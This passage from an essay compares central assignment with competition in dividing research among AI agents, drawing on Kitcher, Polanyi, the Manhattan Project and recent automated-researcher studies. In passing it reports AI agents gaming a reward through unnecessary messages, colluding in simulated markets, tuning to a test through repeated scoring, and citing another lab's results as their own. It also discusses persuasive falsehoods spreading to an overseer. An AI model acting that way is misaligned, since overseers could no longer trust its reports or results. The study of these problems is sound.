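Machine learning has a better answer to Dai's request for a theory. Developers often train several agents together with a single reward for the team's result. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), this reward doesn't show exactly how much each agent contributed, and some agents may become "lazy" because they receive it whether or not they help. The agents have no conflicting interests, but the reward doesn't show which actions were worth repeating.

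Suppose an agent assigns 12 copies to X-rays and eight to models, and a model builder finds the structure. If training rewards all 20 copies equally, it encourages the X-ray work as much as the model building. A better signal would compare the team's result with what would probably have happened if a particular copy had done something else. *COSAC* (2026) describes such a method for agents who act one after another, including teams of language models. The method estimates how much an agent's choice added directly and how much it changed the work of later agents. This is close to the marginal contribution that scientists are rewarded for under Strevens's Marge scheme, except that here the estimate is used to train the agents in what works rather than as an incentive to do it.

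The decision to delegate is even harder to score. Zhang (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that once an agent has handed over a task, nobody observes what would have happened if it hadn't. Among 84 works, Zhang found only one that explicitly estimated the value of individual messages by replacing them with others. Zhang also warns that under a shared reward an agent may learn to give nearly all the work to one assistant that is slightly better than the rest, which would produce Kitcher's crowd of X-ray chemists without any chemist choosing it. Blame is difficult to assign too. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the best method Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested found the decisive mistake in only 33 to 50 percent of failed team runs, although it used an older model,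 GPT-4o.

Credit therefore both motivates people to do useful work and shows everybody which work was useful. Amplification makes that motivation unnecessary if the copies share the goal of the person at the top, but it doesn't show which work was useful. The model that divides questions only imitates the person, so developers don't have to trace a result back through the tree, but the model copies bad subquestions as faithfully as good ones.

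A tree of copies could benefit from separating credit's two jobs, informing others and rewarding the contributor. Citations inform a scientist's colleagues but also help the scientist's career, which creates a reason to inflate them. A tree could record which subquestions contributed to successful answers without rewarding any copy for a good record. The advantage disappears if developers train on the record. Zhang describes agents that send unnecessary messages when training rewards them for each message.

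### Persuasive answers

Wentworth also raises an objection that applies even if every copy is honest. Suppose a copy deep in the tree ignores its question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a stirring argument for it. If the argument is convincing, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next one. Answers that leave out contrary evidence may be especially likely to be passed on, because they sound more certain. In a very large tree, copies send up many such answers, and the ones that reach the top have been selected for persuasiveness, whether or not they are true.

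Persuasive falsehoods could multiply quickly as answers pass up the tree. Suppose Ought's tree has two layers of assistants, each reader gets 100 answers, and one answer in 1,000 from the bottom layer is a persuasive falsehood. If a single falsehood is enough to mislead a reader, about 9.5 percent of the people in the middle layer give misleading answers, and the person at the top is almost certain to be misled. If readers reject 90 percent of the falsehoods, the risk at the top falls to 9.5 percent, but adding a third layer raises it to 61 percent. Readers who each ask 100 questions have to reject about 99 percent of the falsehoods to stop them from multiplying.

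These assumptions are harsh. A sensible reader wouldn't let one odd answer outweigh 99 others, and could ask the same question of several copies that hadn't seen the argument. But copies asked to judge the argument itself may find it as convincing as the reader did.

Another commenter suggested that HCH is vulnerable to this mainly because its members rarely test anything. He asked Wentworth to imagine the people in the tree working in a laboratory, where they could settle many of the subquestions by experiment. In the calculation above, if experiments settled 90 percent of the subquestions and readers rejected 90 percent of the remaining falsehoods, the falsehoods would barely stop multiplying. Experimental results can also surprise everyone in the tree, including the person who asked for them, a benefit that the calculation leaves out.

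Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if people could run experiments, but he still expected them to avoid tests that might refute their answers and to blame someone else's subquestion when a result came out wrong. Experiments on individual subquestions would also reveal little about questions nobody asked.

He also described how copies of himself would organize if they could choose. They would form small teams that met in person, write to each other on open forums, hire independent contractors, and offer bounties for solving problems. These copies would share a goal but would still bring back something much like credit. Wentworth was cautious about this prediction because most people probably think an organization of their own copies would do unusually well, and most of them are probably wrong.

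Rewards for discoveries don't remove the danger of persuasive falsehoods. Strevens's judges can favor a fashionable project too, and Wentworth thinks that convincing but wrong ideas do considerable damage to society today. But a rival who doubts a famous claim can win credit by refuting it, while a copy in the amplification tree attacks a claim only if asked to.

### Paying for subtasks

Credit can go to researchers who solve parts of a problem, not only to whoever finds the final answer. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) models a project already divided into subtasks, some of which researchers can't start until they know the answers to others. Each subtask has its own reward, which goes to the first researcher to publish the solution. A researcher who solves one can publish immediately, or keep the solution secret and get a head start on the next.

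Take two equally able researchers and two subtasks. The first subtask takes half as long as the second on average, and their rewards are $R_1$ and $R_2$. A researcher who has just solved the first can publish, collect $R_1$ and have an even chance of winning the second reward, which is worth $R_1 + R_2/2$ on average. If she keeps quiet, she has a one-in-three chance of solving the second subtask before her rival solves the first, and then she gets both rewards. Otherwise the rival publishes the first solution and the two start the second subtask level. Secrecy is therefore worth

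$$\tfrac{1}{3}(R_1+R_2) + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{R_2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}R_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}R_2$$

Publishing earns a larger reward than secrecy whenever $4R_1 > R_2$. If the first reward, $R_1$, is 1 and the second, $R_2$, is 10, secrecy is worth 7 and publishing 6. If the first reward is instead 5, in proportion to its difficulty, publishing is worth 10 and secrecy about 8.3.

Secrecy can greatly slow a project down. Suppose 20 researchers face ten subtasks that must be done in order, and each subtask would take one researcher a year on average. If everyone publishes each result immediately, they all work on the current subtask and finish the project in about six months. If only the last subtask earns a reward, everyone works alone, and the first to finish takes about five years. Kitcher's prize for the whole structure of the molecule has the same drawback when the work comes in stages.

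Banerjee and colleagues prove that the rule works for any network of subtasks in which no subtask depends on itself. If some researchers are faster than others at everything, rewards in proportion to difficulty make it in everybody's interest to publish immediately, as long as the others do too. The project then takes the shortest possible time on average. When the subtasks form a single line, the rule works even if the estimates of their difficulty are quite wrong. With 20 equally able researchers, the estimates can be off by 90 percent in either direction. Kitcher's prize committee had to know much more to set its prizes well.

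This rule combines assigned subtasks with competition for credit. The closest real example that Banerjee and colleagues discuss is the Polymath project, in which mathematicians solve problems together in public. Its participants published their first results under a shared pseudonym, and the project's wiki later began to record who contributed what. Banerjee and colleagues also cite programming contest experiments in which rewards for intermediate solutions made problem solving more efficient but drew competitors toward the same approach.

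Such herding also occurs in their own model, where some reward schemes that encourage publication lead everyone to work on the same subtask at any moment. This doesn't slow the project when researchers differ only in speed, but it wastes the skills of specialists. Suppose 20 specialists face 20 subtasks that they could do in any order, and each is 19 times faster at her own subtask than at the others. If a specialist takes a year on average to solve her own subtask, the project takes ten years if they herd and about 3.6 years if each works on her own subtask.

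Copies that already share everything wouldn't need these rewards to make them publish, but they could still use the difficulty estimates to decide how much effort to give each subtask. Neither the rewards nor the estimates would correct mistakes in the list of subtasks. If Kitcher's chemists had divided the search for the molecule into 20 steps of X-ray work, none of the steps would have been to build a model, even if the chemists had published every step promptly and received fair credit for it.

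## Who chooses the approaches, and what happens when the chooser is wrong

A director, meaning whoever assigns the work, can easily overlook a method. If she divides the search for the molecule among Kitcher's chemists as 20 steps of X-ray work, for example, she has left out model building. She can also know about both methods and misjudge how promising they are. Kitcher's philosopher-monarch makes neither mistake, because Kitcher gives him perfect judgment as well as complete control of the workforce. Funders, laboratory heads and the agents at the top of a tree don't have perfect judgment. The case for assigning work therefore depends on how much damage their mistakes do, and on whether scientists who choose for themselves would do less damage.

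### Wrong odds and missing methods

In the example so far, 20 chemists know that X-rays have a ceiling of 60 percent and model building a ceiling of 30 percent. A director puts 12 of them on X-rays and 8 on models, while chemists competing for a prize settle at 15 and 5.

Suppose instead that everybody, including the director, has the two ceilings the wrong way round. The director puts 8 chemists on X-rays and 12 on models, which lowers the chance of finding the structure from 78.5 to 75.2 percent. The competitors settle at 5 on X-rays and 15 on models, and their chance falls from 76.0 to 66.4 percent. Competition again puts too many people on the favorite, which here is the worse method.

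The director has a wide margin for this kind of error. Any division with 9 to 14 chemists on X-rays beats the 76.0 percent that competitors reach when they know the true ceilings. X-rays are actually twice as promising as models, but by Kitcher's formula the director will choose a division in that range if she thinks they are anywhere from two-thirds to five times as promising.

She has no such margin if she has never heard of model building. All 20 chemists then use X-rays, and their chance of success is 58.9 percent. Suppose that five of the 20 do know about models. If they are free to choose and want the prize, each of the five gains by switching from X-rays to models. The community then has 15 chemists using X-rays and five building models, and no one has had to convince the other 15 or the director.

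| What people know | Director's split (X-rays, models) | Chance of success | Competitors' split | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the true ceilings | 12, 8 | 78.5% | 15, 5 | 76.0% |
| Everyone has the ceilings reversed | 8, 12 | 75.2% | 5, 15 | 66.4% |
| Only five chemists know about models | 20, 0 | 58.9% | 15, 5 | 76.0% |

Competition therefore works better when people know different things about the options, because each can act on what they know before convincing anyone else. The director does better when everyone has the same information, even if it is wrong.

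The prize also gives the chemists a reason to keep quiet about models, whereas chemists who cared only about finding the structure would tell everyone. If only three of them know about models, each has a 4.5 percent chance of winning, and the community has a 71.5 percent chance of finding the structure. Telling the others would bring in two more model builders, which would raise the community's chance but lower each of the three chemists' own chances to 3.8 percent.

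A director who asked around would do better than competition would. If the five chemists told her about model building, and she believed them, she could move three more people to it and reach 78.5 percent. But she has to think to ask, the chemists have to answer honestly, and she has to recognize that model building deserves the effort.

Disagreement can spread researchers across methods, as a prize can. Suppose half the chemists have the ceilings right and the other half have them reversed. If everybody uses the method she thinks better, 10 people use each, and the chance of success is 77.8 percent, higher than competitors reach when they all know the truth. A director picked at random from this group would average 76.8 percent, because half the time she would be one of the mistaken ones. The benefit comes from differences of opinion, so copies that all hold the same opinion would not get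 it.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The best-known argument against directing research from the center is that nobody can collect the necessary knowledge in time. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made it in *The Republic of Science* (1962) with the example of helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible.

If each helper takes an equal share of a jigsaw puzzle's pieces and works alone, the group makes little progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. Giving every helper a complete duplicate set is slightly better, but the group will hardly outdo its best member. The helpers do far better if they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest can look for the next piece it makes possible. Polanyi thought a director who told each helper what to do would reduce the group to what the director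 could achieve alone.

He believed that science works the same way. Each result changes which step is worth taking next, and the scientists working closest to the result see this change first. No scientist understands more than a small part of science well, but each can judge neighboring fields. Because these areas of judgment overlap, scientists can maintain common standards without a central authority.

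Polanyi's first group of helpers looks much like weak HCH, in which copies work on separate pieces and can't see one another's results. His third group is closer to strong HCH, which has shared memory. The puzzle is therefore a good argument for letting the branches of a tree communicate, and a reason to be careful about dividing a question before anyone knows how the parts fit.

The jigsaw analogy applies less well to rival approaches. A jigsaw puzzle has one solution, every piece belongs in it, and a wrong piece usually doesn't fit, so the helpers don't have to decide whether to pursue a theory that looks wrong. When scientists compare rival treatments, seeing everybody's results can do harm, as it did in Zollman's simulations.

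Polanyi also assumes a director who tells helpers what to do and learns nothing from them. The agent in a tree can ask what each copy has found and then send out new questions, as in the step-by-step search for the molecule. Polanyi's objection is stronger if the director doesn't know whom to ask, or if no helper would think to report the useful observation.

### Rivalry by design

A director who knows that her judgment is unreliable can set up several approaches herself. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson explained when this can save money. Early estimates of a project's cost and performance are often badly wrong, but they improve once people start building. Starting several competing designs and choosing among them after the first results can therefore be cheaper than picking one at the outset.

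Suppose an air force wants a new aircraft, and each possible design will cost $100 million to complete on average, with a standard deviation of $30 million. A $5 million prototype reveals a design's true cost. If the air force prototypes and completes one design, it spends $105 million on average. If it pays for four prototypes and completes the cheapest design, it spends about $89 million. A fifth prototype would cost more than it saves. If prototypes cost $20 million each, or if the early estimates were accurate to within about $5 million, the air force should choose a single design from the start.

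This director needs only a rough idea of how wrong her estimates might be and what it costs to improve them. She doesn't need to know which design is best, but Nelson's argument does require that the good design be among the ones she starts.

The Manhattan Project is the famous case of planned rivalry. In the spring of 1942 its scientific leaders were considering five ways to make the material for an atomic bomb. Three separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, a porous barrier or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. James Conant, one of the leaders, argued that dropping any of them then might mean unknowingly dropping the fastest. The program pursued all five at first, but abandoned the centrifuge later that year.

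The leaders also kept a minority working on an unpopular idea. In 1943, most of the bomb designers at the Los Alamos laboratory worked on a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another. Seth Neddermeyer wanted to squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives instead. Many colleagues were skeptical, but the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let him pursue the idea with a small group. In 1944, measurements showed that a gun would be too slow for plutonium from the reactors, and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around Neddermeyer's approach. Neddermeyer and du Toit both worked on approaches that most experts rated lower, but only Neddermeyer had a director who chose to support him.

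But the leaders also missed an option. Outside the project, Philip Abelson was working for the US Navy on thermal diffusion, another way of separating uranium. The project's leaders looked at it early on but did not pursue it. In 1944 Oppenheimer learned how much progress Abelson had made, and the project quickly built a thermal diffusion plant. By the spring of 1945, the former rival approaches were steps in a single process, with uranium passing through the thermal plant, then the barrier plant, then the electromagnetic one.

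Abelson's method was available because someone outside the director's control had paid for it. The history therefore supports planned rivalry, but it also partly supports Polanyi. It is also only one success, chosen with hindsight, from a project with a wartime budget of about $2 billion. Few directors can afford to start five approaches at full scale, and most have to decide which proposals deserve even a first trial.

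### How well AI models judge research proposals

An AI agent at the top of a tree would have to make such decisions, perhaps thousands of times. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well current models make them. It gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked how often the models preferred the same one as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the 135 proposals in reply to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers looked at the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

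Researchers who had not talked to that person agreed with the preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The models scored between about 41 and 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. The best was Claude Fable 5, which rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 at its highest. It was the only model to improve with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals directly and when scoring each one separately. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by around 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, greater general ability has clearly not brought agreement with researchers.

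Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions told them not to. About 42 percent of their explanations relied on this criterion when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 same-question pairs. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs with different questions, so part of its shortfall may be easy to fix.

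An AI director may be especially prone to this second mistake because it writes the question and then reads the answers. A proposal implying that the question was the wrong one would presumably score badly.

The researchers' 77 percent applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for having a clear winner. Agreement between the researchers' first, unfiltered preferences was 53 percent, barely better than chance. Discussion raised agreement with outside researchers from 59 to 68 percent for judgments made with strong confidence but lowered it for the rest. The discussions showed why the researchers differed. In 23 percent of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17 percent one of them had misread the proposal.

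Two human directors drawn from this group would often fund different proposals, which is a good reason not to give either of them the whole budget. The researchers did work quickly, though, with 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals before the discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Unlike the models, the researchers also had a chance to talk to a colleague.

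Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would have succeeded. A judge that agreed perfectly with geologists in 1930 would have turned du Toit down. Training an AI director to match expert preferences might therefore make it better at ordinary choices but worse at supporting the neglected approaches that Kitcher wanted somebody to pursue.

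The harm done by a director's poor judgment depends on whether she backs one method or both. Suppose she must choose between X-rays and model building, and picks the better one 60 percent of the time, like Fable 5. If she gives all 20 chemists to the method she prefers, the average chance of finding the structure is 47.1 percent. For a director who is right 77 percent of the time, it is 52.1 percent. If they instead put 12 chemists on their preferred method and 8 on the other, their chances rise to 77.2 and 77.7 percent, respectively. Better judgment therefore adds five percentage points when a director backs one method, but only half a point when she backs both.

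Splitting the workforce between two methods helps only if both are on the list of approaches. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then matched these against papers published in the same areas in 2026. Together, the proposals drew on the literature as widely as a human research community and covered that community's tasks and methods, but they rarely included the concrete approaches that people pursued.

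Blinded expert reviewers mostly doubted that the mismatch with human papers meant the models had found opportunities people missed. They rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers in expected success, and the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst of all. These ratings are again expectations, and experts may underrate unfamiliar ideas. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that an AI director could produce a good list of approaches on its own, since it would tend to name the right areas and miss the particular approach that works. In Kitcher's story, the director would know that chemists were trying to find the molecule's structure, and that some of them used models, but would not propose the model that solved it.

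### Calls instead of assignments

Asaria and colleagues designed their society of researchers to work without a director who can produce that list. They argue that a planner has to know beforehand which questions will prove productive, and that this knowledge is scattered and mostly doesn't exist yet. They cite Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among many people and that no one person ever has all of it. In their system, Research City, AI agents decide what to propose and compete for one pool of computing time.

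The competing agents are called principal investigators, after the scientists who lead research groups. Each keeps its identity, memories and record from one project to the next. The designers give each one a general approach to research, a tolerance for risk and a role. Mavericks propose uncertain work with large possible rewards, followers extend results that already look good, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. The investigators belong to labs, each with its own short mandate.

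Funding goes through the same steps each time:

1. A human, whom Asaria and colleagues call the mayor, issues a call with a topic, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which labs receive it.
2. Every investigator in those labs either writes a proposal, with a method and a budget, or declines and argues in writing against doing the work.
3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One considers whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
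4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the call's budget runs out, and any money left over returns to the pool.
5. Each winning investigator directs about a hundred agents, who carry out the project in fixed stages and report where every number came from.

The mayor can also rewrite the judges' instructions, grade proposals alongside them and change the size of the pool, but does not tell investigators what to work on. The labs therefore compete over which approaches to pursue, while the agents inside a funded project work on assigned subtasks. Asaria and colleagues think it is right to assign work within a project, because the funded proposal has already settled which approach to pursue.

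Grants have an advantage over prizes when an approach needs many workers at once, as in the S-shaped version of Kitcher's example, because a grant can pay for a hundred agents from the start. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes a platform that works more like Kitcher's prize. It gives computing resources to agents that have already shown scientific progress. This avoids spending resources on empty promises, but it does little for approaches that need resources before they can show any progress.

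Asaria and colleagues rely on reviewers instead of an auction because language models in simulated markets favored fast bids over good ones and tended to collude. The reviewers' written refusals also explain to the mayor why a call was a bad idea, which a planner rarely learns. In a separate test, Asaria and colleagues asked one group for hand-checkable proofs of tighter bounds on R(5,5), a number in combinatorics whose known bounds come from computer searches. The group found no such proof and didn't invent one, but reported the best bounds it could verify and where each technique failed.

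### Growing a model from a smaller one

Research City has about 10,000 agents, of whom a few hundred are principal investigators. Over several funding calls, they submitted around 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. No human intervened between the opening of a call and the first reports.

The mayor's first direction was to improve pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The call suggested no technique, and the labs settled on growth after reading the literature. Growth means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One of the first labs measured a small gain, but its paper left open whether the budget should include the compute used to train the small model, and whether the gain came from the small model's weights or from the training schedule that growth imposes. Another lab found that a similar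 result could appear to save compute or not, depending on how the compute was counted.

Later, the mayor sent a call to every lab. A lab with no part in the earlier work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and to count the small model's training as part of the grown model's computing. The lab prepared the training text from scratch, so its ordinary model performed quite differently from the earlier lab's, and it compared the grown model only with its own baseline. The advantage was more than twice as large as in the earlier paper. The grown model had 17 percent lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and reached the same quality as the baseline with about 30 percent less computing. The lab trained three models each way, and the differences among the ordinary models were nearly a hundred times smaller than the gap between the grown and ordinary models.

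Several other labs, which never exchanged messages, tested whether growth still comes out ahead when the training of the small model is counted. Their results conflict, so the 30 percent saving remains one lab's disputed result. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

This disagreement is some of the best evidence for the design. A tree of delegated questions would have returned the first lab's small gain to the agent at the top, perhaps with its two open questions attached, and that agent would have had to decide whether to pursue them. In Research City, a lab that wanted to test the claim could apply for the money directly. A grant to test a claim doesn't depend on whether the claim holds up, so a lab loses no funding over a negative result. Labs also reported that widening a model late in training ruined it, that two remedies for a demographic bias didn't work, and that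 a prediction in a lab's own proposal was wrong.

The first paper stated the accounting question openly, and a planner who read it could have assigned somebody to answer it. The mayor did something similar by writing each later call in response to the labs' papers. Asaria and colleagues therefore seem too hard on planners when they suggest that a planner would have had to decide beforehand that the accounting was the problem. The labs' unprompted contributions were the choice of growth and the particular design of the experiment that included the small model in the accounting.

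The choice of growth is also concerning. The call named no technique, and there are many ways to improve pretraining, but the society's work still converged on one. Growth may have been the best opportunity, or agents with similar tastes may have read the same papers and reached the same conclusion, as Kitcher's chemists all chose X-rays. An open call avoids the director's blind spot only if some of the agents who answer it know or believe something the others don't.

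The judges could narrow the choice further. On the same proposals, the method and value judges gave average scores within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge averaged about 12 points lower. Either the investigators wrote few bold proposals, or that judge is too strict. Asaria and colleagues propose to find out by rescoring the proposals with different instructions for the judge.

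Judges with poor taste may do less harm than judges who share a preference. Suppose 20 chemists apply for eight grants, and five of them want to build models. Judges who chose at random would leave out model building only about 5 percent of the time, while judges who all preferred X-rays would leave it out every time. When judges can see an investigator's reputation, Asaria and colleagues plan a lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff, which would weaken the advantage of a famous name.

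Using agents as researchers also creates problems that human funders don't have. One small call drew almost a hundred proposals because an agent can write one with so little effort. In another project, an agent looked through the list of jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The labs' formal separation had not stopped one from using another's results, which matters when their agreement is supposed to count as independent evidence.

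Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the society with a central planner that has the same amount of computing. They mention one small precedent, in which a network of 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. That experiment shows that some organization can beat none, but it doesn't compare competition with assignment. They plan to give a planner and an unorganized swarm the same calls and budget as the society, then measure how varied the funded projects are, how well the judges' scores predict later reviews, and how much each dollar of computing produces.

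They leave open which kind of planner would make a fair comparison. A planner who assigned projects from their own list would probably miss whatever they hadn't thought of. One who first asked every lab for ideas and then split the budget among several of them would be much harder to beat.

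## Whether copies of one model spread out unless told to

A planner who asks 20 copies of one model for ideas gains little if all 20 suggest X-rays. Human chemists differ in training, temperament and opinion, so a few of them may like model building before anyone offers a prize for it. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tastes. Their answers vary because a language model picks its words partly at random, but that randomness may not be enough to produce rival approaches. Several research teams have tested this since 2025.

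### Nine copies, with and without directions

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, imitated this with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from the labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

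$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that is right 70 percent of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and so could tune their methods to the test.

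The more relevant comparison here is between two teams of nine copies. In both teams, each copy had its own workspace, and the copies shared a forum for findings and a common store of code. In one team, every agent began with a different and deliberately vague research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives two examples: one agent was to use tools for examining a model's inner workings, and another to think about reweighting the data. Agents in the other team received no directions, and they soon settled on similar ideas and progressed more slowly. The undirected team's final score was almost three times the human one, so a little under 0.7.

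To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the active agents were working on at each moment:

$$H = -\sum_f p_f \log_2 p_f$$

where $p_f$ is the share of agents working in family $f$. If all nine agents work in the same family, the entropy is 0 bits. If each has a family to itself, it is 3.17 bits, and if six share one family while the other three work alone, it is about 1.4. The entropy of the undirected team collapsed quickly as its agents crowded into a few families, while the directed team stayed spread out.

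There was only one team of each kind, so part of the difference may be luck. Counting families is also a coarse measure, since two methods can both use self-training and have little else in common. It would miss the kind of gap that *IdeaTaste* found in concrete approaches.

The directed agents did well with directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. This supports Kitcher's view that somebody should work on the approach that looks worse. It also suggests that a director with firm opinions about what will work should be careful not to put them all into the assignments.

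An AI director at the top of a tree might not write such a varied list of assignments. When Wen and colleagues had Claude produce a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and agents who worked from it did much worse. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

The agents' methods also generalized poorly. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, but the second one Wen and colleagues tried scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding. When they tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that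 their brief trial was at fault. But all nine agents had also been optimizing for one score on one pair of small models, so their different starting directions varied the methods but not the test that selected among them.

### Five starting ideas that became one

The agents in Anthropic's larger study of August 2026 normally chose their own directions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Before each run, four other Claude agents wrote a survey of published methods. Each copy read the survey, picked methods, trained the small model, and shared its scores and code with the others.

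Within each problem, the agents converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The favorite differed from problem to problem and, as Anthropic noted in its summary, was usually the one favored in the research literature. The agents had all read the same survey, so we can't tell from the study how much of the agreement came from the survey and how much from the model. On two of the ten problems, the agents switched together from one family of methods to another about halfway through, because the second scored better.

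Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agents directions. They paid 28 experienced researchers for 30 ideas and compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't. The human ideas made no difference to the scores. But the five agents in a run all started from the same human idea, so the comparison couldn't show whether giving them different ideas would help.

Chen and colleagues did test variety in a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. They ran three kinds of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one, and teams in which each agent had a different one. Teams with five different ideas had an early entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equally popular families, so these teams were using the equivalent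 of 3.7 and 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families out of a possible eight. Teams with no human idea had the highest final scores, but the differences were within the noise.

This result weakens the lesson of the April experiment, and it is based on seven teams of each kind instead of one. Differences between the two studies might explain the disagreement. Jailbreak defenses have a large literature, so the agents may have found a good family of defenses quickly and had little to gain from trying others. The August agents also had explicit permission to drop the human idea if another clearly worked better. A starting direction seems to produce some early exploration, but how long it lasts depends on whether anything keeps the agents working on different approaches.

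Early agreement isn't necessarily a mistake. Across the ten problems, how widely a team explored did not predict its score. The average run reached about 80 percent of its final score in its first quarter, and later work mostly refined the team's existing work. If a team had already chosen the best family of approaches, exploring for longer would have wasted computing time. But the agents can't tell from their own scores how well an abandoned family would have done with more work.

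A novelty rule pushed the agents further from their favorites than the human ideas did. Chen and colleagues reran two problems and allowed an agent to train a method only if another model with web access judged it sufficiently surprising. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The new methods matched or beat the old ones on the scores the agents were optimizing. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the new method was much safer than the old one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training.

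People who read the same literature can converge too. The best human ideas on these two problems had novelty ratings of only 36 and 41. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

### Thinking alike and copying the leader

Agents may converge because each would have made the same choice alone, or because they see one agent doing well and copy it. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 barely communicated at first, which helps to separate these causes. Their job was to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, with no advice about how to do it. After 104 hours, their assistant scored 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own version.

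Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. It made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents had 447 datasets to choose from and looked at 43. None of the agents tested the collection against another source under equal conditions. They could read one another's files, but for the first 15 hours they wrote no notes to teammates and borrowed no models, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the agreement mainly to the agents' shared starting beliefs.

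At hour 36, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained depended on that one collection, and started a new line of models on different data. The new line scored about 55 when the team's best was about 62, and the agent dropped it after one round of experiments. A second alternative was also dropped. The comparison was hardly fair, because the new data had received one round of work and the old data a day and a half of work by four agents. The agent was in the position of Kitcher's lone deserter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the clearest limit on such a team is how many different ideas it tries, and suggest that a team of different models might converge less.

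Isolated copies can drift apart after a similar start. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which six agents worked on training a small language model without seeing one another's results. Five of the six found the same first improvement, but those that got further followed separate paths and ended with methods that couldn't be combined. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight runs of one model on one task from the same starting point. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and each run tended to stay in what the paper calls an "idea basin", refining ideas close to those it already had. Small accidents early in a run apparently decide which basin an agent enters, and it then has trouble leaving.

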